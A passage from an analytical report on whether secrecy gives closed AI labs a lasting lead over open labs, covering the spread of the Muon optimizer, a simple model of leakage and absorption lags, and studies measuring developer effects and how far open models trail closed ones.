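Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 1.2 billion weights and predicted from the results that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion weights. Muon's results also kept improving as the number of tokens per step grew, while AdamW's did not. This is useful to a large lab because using more tokens per step lets it divide the work among more GPUs.

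These models differ in design from the ones Wen and colleagues used, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a lab that rejected Muon because of the earlier prediction would probably have made a mistake, and could have discovered this only by running larger tests.

The gains from some techniques grow with scale, so a small test can greatly understate them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run.

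Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the training runs of 2023. They estimated that 88% of the progress they could account for since 2012, measured logarithmically, came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. They concluded that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms than smaller developers have.

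The evidence for that conclusion is thin. None of their models had more than 29 million weights, so the estimates for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found improvements of this kind to be negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for algorithms that worked well at those scales. If so, researchers who focused on small models might find more algorithms that help small labs.

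The smaller changes made to transformers after 2017, such as RMSNorm and SwiGLU, gave about the same benefit at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested. A closed lab is much more likely to take techniques like these from the literature than a replacement for the transformer. The advantage of size therefore probably comes less from bigger gains per technique than from being able to find out which techniques work.

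Techniques also tend to improve a model less in combination than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, they got a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. Some changes probably fix the same weakness, so a lab with a well-developed recipe should expect less from a new technique than its inventors reported.

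Combinations of published techniques can also fail until someone finds the cause. Zhipu found it when latent attention performed badly with Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that certain weights in one model trained better after being switched back to AdamW.

### Inventing a technique and proving it

Inventing a technique often takes very little compute. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 innovations in his catalogue needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and that about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no operations, though some still required many GPUs. ZeRO, a method for dividing training among GPUs, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

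These estimates cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique. They leave out failed attempts, and most leave out later large-scale tests. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10²⁴ operations in 2028, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1.

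Suppose a closed lab is planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations and wants to test 100 published techniques. It tries all of them on small models, the best ten on larger models, and the best two in runs a hundredth the size of the final one. It also trains one baseline at each size.

| Stage | Runs, including the baseline | Operations per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 101 | 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²² |
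| Larger models | 11 | 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| A hundredth of the final run | 3 | 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The whole programme takes about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, this would cost about $5 million. The last three runs account for 96% of the compute, and screening all 100 techniques for 0.3%. The programme takes about 5,000 times as much compute as the experiments in the original FlashAttention paper.

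Few university groups could pay for the last stage of testing, but it would be a tiny expense for a closed lab that spends $1 billion a year on compute. So these labs are better placed than most inventors of a technique to find out how useful it is. DeepSeek and Moonshot can also afford tests of this size, and they publish many of the results. When a developer reports that a technique worked in a trillion-weight model, other labs can skip some of the smaller tests and check whether it works with their own training recipe.

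### How Muon reached large models

Keller Jordan and others developed Muon, a training method, during an informal contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest used code that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had released. Jordan described Muon online in 2024, and within about a year developers had used it to train some of the largest open-weight models.

AdamW adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update computed during training. For example, if the computed update is a matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0.1), it is forty times as strong in one direction as in the other. Muon replaces it with a matrix close to one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weights change by about the same amount in both directions.

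Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. It first shrinks the matrix until its strength in every direction, x, is at most 1. In a simple version of the method, each round then turns x into

1.5x − 0.5x³

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one round, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three, while a strength of 1 stays the same. Muon uses a more complicated polynomial that needs fewer rounds for very small strengths.

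To make Muon work in larger models, Moonshot's engineers gradually shrank the weights during training, as AdamW does, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parts of the model, according to *MuonAll* (2025). They then trained a model of 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it with checkpoints from earlier in training.

Another problem appeared in still larger models, where attention scores can keep growing until training fails. Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each attention head after an update. If the score is above a limit, it shrinks the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. With a limit of 100 and a score of 400, for example, it could halve both matrices, which cuts the score to 100. Moonshot used MuonClip to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

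Other developers could not use this technique without adapting it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key matrix. If each head scaled down that matrix whenever its own attention scores were too high, the keys could shrink to almost nothing. The model's developers therefore divided the correction unevenly between queries and keys.

#### Fitting Muon to a lab's hardware

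Muon needs a whole matrix at once, but large labs divide their matrices among many GPUs. *Dion* (2025) considers a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, for which Muon would in theory add only 0.5% to the computation. With the software available at the time, however, groups of up to 1,024 GPUs would have repeated some of each other's calculations.

Moonshot avoided most of this extra work partly by luck. *Dion3* (2026) points out that Moonshot's models use many small experts, which keeps most matrices small, and that the company's way of dividing work among GPUs happened to suit Muon. Older versions of two common software libraries, PyTorch and Megatron-LM, also stored the data in a convenient order, which later versions abandoned. A lab with larger matrices or different software could have confirmed that its models learned faster per token with Muon and still saved no time.

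Engineers have since removed some of these obstacles. The developers of Motif 3 assign each matrix to a single GPU, so the others don't repeat its calculation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes versions of Muon and MuonClip built into Nvidia's training library. A lab that uses the library can try both optimizers without writing the code itself, but it still has to test whether they improve its models. A closed lab with its own training software also has to add the optimizers to that software.

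#### Hiring the inventor

People also carry techniques into closed labs. By August 2026, Keller Jordan was a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation. Philippe Tillet, Triton's first author, had joined the company earlier. OpenAI could learn how Muon works from the public post without hiring Jordan, but an inventor also knows things that a post leaves out, such as which variants failed and which settings are fragile, and can judge related ideas quickly.

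Jordan's move gives OpenAI access to that knowledge, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trains its models with Muon. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring, because newcomers need time to learn how the firm itself works. Muon is a good example, because much of the work of making it run in large models concerned the shape of the matrices, the type of attention and how the software divided the matrices among GPUs. At OpenAI, the engineers who built the training system know those details best.

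## The argument that one-way secrecy gives a lasting advantage

OpenAI could read Keller Jordan's public description of Muon and later hire Jordan, but outsiders can't read how OpenAI trains its own models. A lab in this position, which uses published work and doesn't publish its own, seems bound to stay ahead, since it has everything its rivals have and something more. The argument that such an advantage lasts has five premises:

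1. Closed labs can use published work cheaply and soon.
2. Outsiders get a closed lab's private methods only late.
3. Techniques add up, so a lab with both public and private methods has the full benefit of both.
4. Secrecy slows neither the lab's own research nor public research.
5. The resulting margin is large enough to matter beside differences in compute and data.

People who have worked in AI labs disagree about whether secrecy gives a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that American labs' private methods could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute if the labs stopped them from leaking. A month later, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" in an interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*.

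### A simple model of the lead

A small model can illustrate what the two sides disagree about, though its numbers are not estimates. It measures progress as the natural logarithm of compute-equivalent gain, so that successive gains can be added instead of multiplied. Progress of 0.55, for example, means a gain of e^0.55, equivalent to about 1.73 times as much compute.

Suppose a closed lab finds private methods worth c a year, and open labs together publish methods worth p a year. The closed lab uses public methods after an absorption lag of a years, and open labs use the closed lab's methods after a leakage lag of b years. After t years, the two sides have

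closed lab: ct + p(t − a)

open labs: pt + c(t − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the closed lab's lead, cb − pa.

The table starts with c and p at 0.55, b at nine months and a at three months. At these values, total progress is a factor of 3.0 a year, somewhat below the factor of 4 that Amodei guessed in early 2025.

| Case | Calculation | Lead | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
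| Starting case | 0.55 × 0.75 − 0.55 × 0.25 | 0.275 | 1.3 times |
| Private methods leak after three months | 0.55 × 0.25 − 0.55 × 0.25 | 0 | None |
| Public research stops | 0.55 × 0.75 − 0 | 0.41 | 1.5 times |
| The lab has no private methods | 0 − 0.55 × 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.87 times |
| Nothing leaks for three years | 0.55 × 3 − 0.55 × 0.25 | 1.51 | 4.5 times |

In the starting case, the lead stays at 1.3 because old secrets leak as fast as the lab finds new ones. A growing lead would require secrets that don't leak. If the lab's own research stopped, the lead would be gone within nine months, so the advantage can last for years only if the lab keeps finding new secrets.

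If public research stopped, the closed lab's lead would rise to 1.5, but everyone's progress would fall from a factor of 3.0 a year to 1.7. After two years, the lab's methods would have improved about threefold instead of ninefold. A lab that wants the best possible models soon would not accept that, though one that cares only about its rank might.

Reading other people's papers can't by itself put a lab ahead, because its rivals read the same papers. In the model, a closed lab with no private methods would be slightly behind, because open labs are assumed to use public methods immediately. Open labs actually need time to test one another's work too. If they took as long as the closed lab, published methods would give neither side an advantage. If the closed lab were three months quicker, it would gain about 15%, but that gain would come from its staff and its compute for experiments, and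 the lab would keep it even if it published everything. Secrecy therefore contributes only the term cb. Aschenbrenner's case doesn't depend on published work, since he thought academia had become "surprisingly irrelevant" to progress at the leading labs.

### Whether published work is cheap to use

Testing and adapting an openly published method costs money. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that copying an idea also takes time and effort, so even an inventor who publishes can have an effective monopoly for a time.

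Liang made a similar point about DeepSeek's open models at a meeting with investors in May 2026. According to Liu (2026), of the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, Liang said that having access to the models did not make it easy for other companies to match DeepSeek's running costs, since many lacked the ability or the will to do the necessary work. The remarks come from a leaked transcript. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) warned that software had produced the transcript from a recording and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, but investors told Li and Wen (2026), of China's *National Business Daily*, that it was genuine.

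For a leading closed lab, however, testing costs little compared with its total spending on compute. The delay can be short too. Andrew Carr, another former OpenAI employee, had applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models by Liang's July 2024 interview, two months after the paper came out. This doesn't show how quickly a large lab could do the same in its main training run, which may have started before the paper appeared.

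The delay in absorbing public methods matters more than the expense. If the closed lab in the model took nine months to absorb them instead of three, its lead would be zero. If it took a year, it would be behind, despite having secrets of its own. A secretive lab that stopped following the literature could end up in this position, which is the "lockout" that Cohen and Levinthal warned about.

### How private methods get out

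People carry methods out of closed labs. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Latent Space co-host Shawn Wang said that researchers from different labs talk at San Francisco parties, and that those who change jobs take their knowledge with them because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. On Wang's podcast, the programmer George Hotz revealed that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart explained that an algorithmic secret is harder to secure than the weights because it can be a couple of lines of code.

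Rivals can also reconstruct a method from hints. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came fairly close to matching it, scoring 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Even the announcement of a result can help other labs, because they learn from it that an approach works. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also repeats hearsay that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the approach.

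*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the whole history of language models as a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. In its tests, open models took eight and a half months to match the scores of the first version of o1, and five to six months to match those of the leading agent models of late 2025. These times also depend on compute, data and independent discovery, so they don't directly measure how long a secret lasts.

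Finally, a rival can train on a closed model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek used only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying an American model in this way to build Kimi K3. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if such accusations are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". On that view, much of the free-riding is by open labs on closed ones, whereas the argument for one-way secrecy assumes the reverse.

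Training on a model's outputs gives a rival some of that model's abilities without the methods behind them. Epoch AI guesses that this training can narrow a compute gap by a factor of several, but not close a tenfold gap. It works less well for much smaller models, and developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. A closed lab can also refuse to sell access to its strongest models.

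Aschenbrenner knew that secrets were leaking and thought labs could stop it. He argued that only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. He compared AI labs to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets and their profits even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. But AI labs, unlike trading firms, sell a product that rivals can query millions of times a day. Liang, who founded a quantitative trading firm before DeepSeek, told his interviewer that there are no secrets in technology, but added that "replication requires time and cost".

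Some knowledge spreads slowly. Alessio Fanelli, Wang's co-host, said that copying a finished product is easier than copying the process that led to it, and that a lab that copies only the product soon falls behind again. Wang thought the skill of running very large GPU clusters would be especially hard to steal, because much of it is specific to one company's data centres. Data recipes are also hard to infer from a model's weights.

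A small amount of such knowledge can account for most of a lab's lead. Suppose that methods worth 0.35 of the closed lab's 0.55 of yearly progress leak after six months, and that data recipes and engineering skill worth the other 0.20 leak after two years. Then cb becomes 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.575, and the lead rises from 1.3 to about 1.5. The slow-leaking knowledge makes up just over a third of the lab's progress but 70% of cb. A closed lab would therefore gain more by protecting its data recipes than by hiding its architecture.

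### Methods that replace one another

The formula assumes that every new technique adds its full gain to the others. This is roughly true of techniques that do different jobs. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss combines FlashAttention, mixture-of-experts layers and a compact number format, and none of them makes another unnecessary.

Techniques that do the same job tend to replace one another. Suppose a closed lab has a private way of shrinking the KV cache that is worth a factor of 1.30. Six months later, an open lab publishes a different way, worth 1.35, that can't be combined with the first. The closed lab can switch to the public method and get 1.35, but not 1.30 × 1.35 = 1.76. Its rivals can get 1.35 too, so the private method has lost all its value, even though nobody outside the lab ever learned it.

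Grouped-query attention, latent attention and DeepSeek-V4's merged entries are largely alternative ways to shrink the KV cache, and DeepSeek dropped latent attention when it adopted merged entries. Gundlach and colleagues found that even when techniques work together, their gains may overlap.

In the model, replacing a secret with a public method has the same effect on the lead as faster leakage. If public methods made half of the lab's secrets worthless after three months and the rest lasted nine, the secrets would last six months on average, and the lead would fall from 1.3 to 1.15.

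Big changes of approach can replace many techniques at once. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that a closed lab started each one and took a new lead. A lab that is good at starting such eras can profit from secrecy every time, but its older secrets give it little protection if a rival starts the next one.

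### What secrecy costs

Researchers often want to publish because it makes their reputation, so secrecy can make recruitment harder. Bostrom thought the desire to publish was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever recognised the recruitment problem early. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being, but that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI, mainly because someone unscrupulous might misuse it.

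Secrecy makes it harder for closed labs to recruit researchers, but they have since found that they can make up for this with high pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for purchasing power.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim at a company event in November 2023. "If you do [AI research] in secret, you fall behind," he said, according to Verdict. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so LeCun was also defending his employer's strategy. His prediction has not come true so far, since closed labs had the best models in late 2026. But those labs also had the most compute, so their success doesn't prove that secrecy did them no harm.

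Maintaining a private technique takes work that outsiders rarely see. When many people use a public method, they fix its faults and adapt it to new chips, as engineers did with FlashAttention. A lab with a private variant has to do that work alone, and repeat it whenever the public software around it changes.

Secrecy within a lab slows research more directly, because colleagues can't freely discuss their work. Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might slow a lab by 10% and thought this worthwhile for the United States as a whole. In the model, a 10% fall in private progress leaves the lead unchanged if ideas take ten months to leak instead of nine, so security measures that delay leakage by more than a month increase the lead. However, the lab would lose ground to any closed rival that didn't slow down, which is why Aschenbrenner called the problem a tragedy of the commons.

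Secrecy may also speed up private research by making it more profitable. Bostrom discusses an old economic argument that firms invest less in new ideas when others can use them freely. If closed labs had to publish everything, they might spend less on experiments. Bostrom finds the evidence inconclusive, partly because openness saves researchers from repeating one another's work.

Secrecy's effect on public research is easier to predict. Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the best scientists may soon have to join one of a few secretive labs to work at the frontier. Every researcher who does so lowers p and raises c. Most of the published techniques in Barnett's catalogue came from companies, several of which now publish much less, so secrecy has very probably slowed public research already. Slower public research widens a closed lab's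 lead in the model, but it also leaves the lab with less to borrow.

### Closed labs also hide methods from one another

So far the model has included only one closed lab. If there are several, c stands for what one closed lab finds by itself. The other closed labs' methods leak to that lab just as they leak to open labs, and if the delay is the same, those methods give it no advantage over the open labs.

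Suppose three closed labs find different methods and together produce the 0.55 a year that one lab produced before. Each lab's c is then about 0.183, so its lead over the open labs is 0.183 × 0.75 − 0.55 × 0.25, or zero. If the three shared their methods only with each other, each would be 1.3 ahead.

If all three instead find the same methods independently, each has the full 0.55 and is 1.3 ahead of the open labs, but none leads the other two, and each has paid for the same research. Real labs are probably somewhere in between, because they work on similar problems but don't find all the same solutions.

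Open labs avoid some of this waste by pooling what they find. In Bostrom's example of research without sharing, a breakthrough needs five ideas, and a lab has a 50% chance of finding each one within a few years. Its chance of finding all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A lab with twice as many researchers has a 75% chance of finding each idea and a 24% chance of finding all five, so doubling its size makes it nearly eight times as likely to succeed. If four of the ideas were public, the small lab would have a 50% chance of success and the large one 75%. Small closed labs therefore lose the most when closed labs hide ideas from one another.

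Secrets probably reach other closed labs sooner than open ones. Many of the leading closed labs are in or near San Francisco, and Epoch AI suggests that knowledge spreading between neighbouring firms helps them as a group. If the three closed labs learned one another's methods after three months, while open labs still needed nine, each would be 1.2 ahead of the open labs, partly because of what it had learned from the other two.

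### A small margin beside a tenfold compute gap

Bostrom reasoned that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in compute and data. Liang described DeepSeek's position similarly in the leaked transcript. He said that resources were the company's only gap with the United States, and that it often knew which direction to take and how to train but lacked the compute. According to Huxiu, he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had. He even attributed the gap in talent to compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

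Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by copying the leaders' methods. It concluded that they probably couldn't, mainly because the leaders can copy too. Labs with little compute can reconstruct the leaders' innovations, but the leaders can read the literature and study open models, and researchers move in both directions. If both sides gain equally, copying doesn't offset the tenfold gap in compute.

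Two further observations support that conclusion. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving. And MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy all the results they needed. Epoch AI also cites a study of other industries, which found that a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2–3%. This effect is sizeable, but market value is a poor guide to compute.

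The same reasoning limits how much a large closed lab can gain from secrecy. Suppose it has ten times as much compute as the open labs, with the other numbers as in the starting case. Its compute and methods together would put it about 13 times ahead. If its methods leaked immediately, it would still be about 9 times ahead, so secrecy adds to its lead, but most of the lead comes from compute.

Secrecy matters more between labs with similar compute. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on compute, a 1.3-fold advantage over an equally rich open rival is worth roughly $300 million a year. The company would have no such advantage over an equally secretive rival that makes discoveries at the same rate.

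Aschenbrenner expected the margin to be far larger. He assumed that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.2 a year, so a two-year head start would give a lab a tenfold advantage, and a four-year head start would give it a hundredfold one. Liang's estimate in July 2024 was also well above 1.3. He thought the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of 2 coming from model design and training and another factor of 2 from data.

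Aschenbrenner predicted that a few American labs would be far ahead within a couple of years unless their secrets leaked. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed one in December 2026. A gap that small is hard to reconcile with a tenfold advantage in methods among released models. But Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on labs keeping their secrets, so the gap doesn't refute his view of how much well-kept secrets would help. More likely, the secrets leaked or other labs made the same discoveries.

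A modest lead could still become a lasting one if a lab used its best models to speed up its own research. Amodei raised this possibility in 2025 when writing about America's supply of chips, but the idea applies to methods too. If every 0.1 of lead made private research 10% faster, the closed lab's lead would settle at about 1.6 instead of 1.3. It would grow without limit only if every 0.1 sped up research by more than about 24%.

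Once a lab's models are on sale, rivals can use them for their own research too. So for the effect to be that strong, the lab would have to keep its best models to itself, as well as its methods.

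## How large the advantage from private methods is

The 1.3-fold lead in the simple model came from assumed numbers. Researchers have tried to measure the real advantage in two main ways: comparing how well different developers' models perform for the compute that went into them, and measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. Both measures also reflect many factors other than private methods.

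### Comparing developers at equal compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated its training compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. They then fitted the equation

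ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ c + date effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and c is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of y. The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

Because the effects are additive, an effect of size E is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(E/β). Suppose two developers release models in the same month with the same training compute, and one scores 50% and the other 60%. Their log-odds are 0 and 0.405, so the second developer's advantage is equivalent to having about 3.3 times as much compute (10^(0.405/0.79)).

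The date effect measures shared progress, meaning how much better the average model became at a given amount of compute. Between the first third of the period and the last, it was a factor of 7.5. It includes every method that became common, whether a lab published it, an employee leaked it or several labs found it independently. Nearly all of the gain came between the first third and the second. Real progress was probably steadier, so the date effects may partly reflect changes in which models the sample contains.

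To divide up the differences in scores, the researchers added the factors in every possible order and averaged how much each one explained.

| Factor | Share of differences across all 809 models |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Date | 7% |
| Everything else about the model | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues put the developer's share at 14–18%, though it reached 34% in some smaller samples. At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. These add up to 3.9, and a negative remainder specific to GPT-4.5 offset most of the excess.

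Secret methods seem to matter more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally.

#### What the developer effects contain

The table converts the developer effects into compute, relative to a group of small developers.

| Developer | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times |
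| Microsoft | 60 times |
| 01.AI | 23 times |
| xAI | 13 times |
| OpenAI | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 9 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times |
| Google | 6 times |
| Meta | 5 times |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times |

The top three developers all released the weights of many small models, whereas closed labs should be at the top if secrecy were the main source of these effects. The figures for closed labs are also extremely uncertain. OpenAI's standard error is almost as large as its effect, so a 95% interval for its factor runs from about 0.2 to more than 500.

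Nvidia's position is probably due in large part to how the study counts compute. The study lists Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 operations, about what it takes to train a model with 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and the figure leaves out that earlier training.

A developer effect can also reflect better data, more skilled engineers, or tuning to the kind of question in the test. It can reflect compute too, because the equation includes only the compute used to train the finished model. A lab that runs ten times as many experiments may find a better recipe, and the resulting gain would be included in the developer effect.

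The developer effect can also miss real secrets. It is constant for each developer, so the benefit of a method that a lab had to itself for six months ends up mostly in the remainder. If three closed labs share a secret, part of its benefit goes into the date effect. The remainder is large even within a single company. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date. A company's private methods are presumably available to all its teams, so much of that variation must come from what each model was for and how its training went.

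#### Problems with the compute figures

Closed labs don't publish their training compute, so for 16 models the study relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, which came out later. An overestimate would help explain why GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model in the study's equation.

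Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models, and compute still seemed to drive progress at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they list at about 6.3 × 10²⁵ training operations. That figure counts all of V3's weights, although only 37 billion are used for each token. Epoch AI's figure is 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly 20 times lower.

According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, the extra compute explains about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise, and the rest must come from methods and data. So efficiency probably mattered more at the frontier than the 80–90% figure suggests. But this is weak evidence that secrecy gives an advantage, because DeepSeek published most of V3's methods.

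The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data didn't record how much compute they used while answering. OpenAI's method for o1 is one of the clearest cases of a valuable private technique. When Mertens and colleagues added these models back, their estimate of how much frontier progress depended on scale fell somewhat.

### Timing how long open models take to catch up

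Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks for each of their three eras. Within each era, they set the best result to 100, averaged the scores, and measured how long an open model took to pass the first leading closed one. An updated DeepSeek-R1, released in May 2025, caught up with o1-preview after eight and a half months. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

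The claim that the catch-up time halves with each era depends on which closed model the comparison starts from. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Starting from that pair, the catch-up times would be roughly seven months, eight and a half months, and five to six months, so they would not halve with each era. Catching the first model of an era also doesn't mean catching the leaders, which by May 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

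Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model on its combined index and identified the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score higher outright. An earlier calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 gave a lag of three months.

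Results for a single model vary almost as much. After GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, several groups looked for the closed model it most resembled. They include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest lag, based on a public index of test scores.

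| Evaluator | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Public index of many benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

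Other estimates of the gap are similar or somewhat larger. CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

A lag measured in months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate set of 41 software vulnerabilities, the leading models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

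### Why a capability gap is not a technique gap

Compute and data also affect the gap between open and closed models, and an open lab can narrow it without knowing any of the closed lab's methods. To estimate how much of the gap comes from private methods, researchers would have to control for all these factors.

Tuning to benchmarks makes open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see and so can't train for. The open model GLM-5.2 also trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by more on a private test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test. On CAISI's private programming test, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%, though that test may simply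 be harder.

Training on rivals' outputs also narrows the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for American alternatives, so its judgement of the scale deserves some caution. Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, a fully open model, to put an upper bound on this effect. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, using a recipe that included other models' outputs.

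Release dates can distort the lag in either direction. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Suppose an open lab releases a matching model six months after a closed lab does. If the closed lab waited four months longer than the open lab between training and release, the real lag is ten months. Closed labs may also have stronger models that they never release. Epoch AI's index can't include these because it relies on public test scores, and neither can Mertens and colleagues' equation, which requires a figure for training compute. A lab's most valuable secrets may therefore be in models that both studies miss.

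#### Setting the lag against the compute gap

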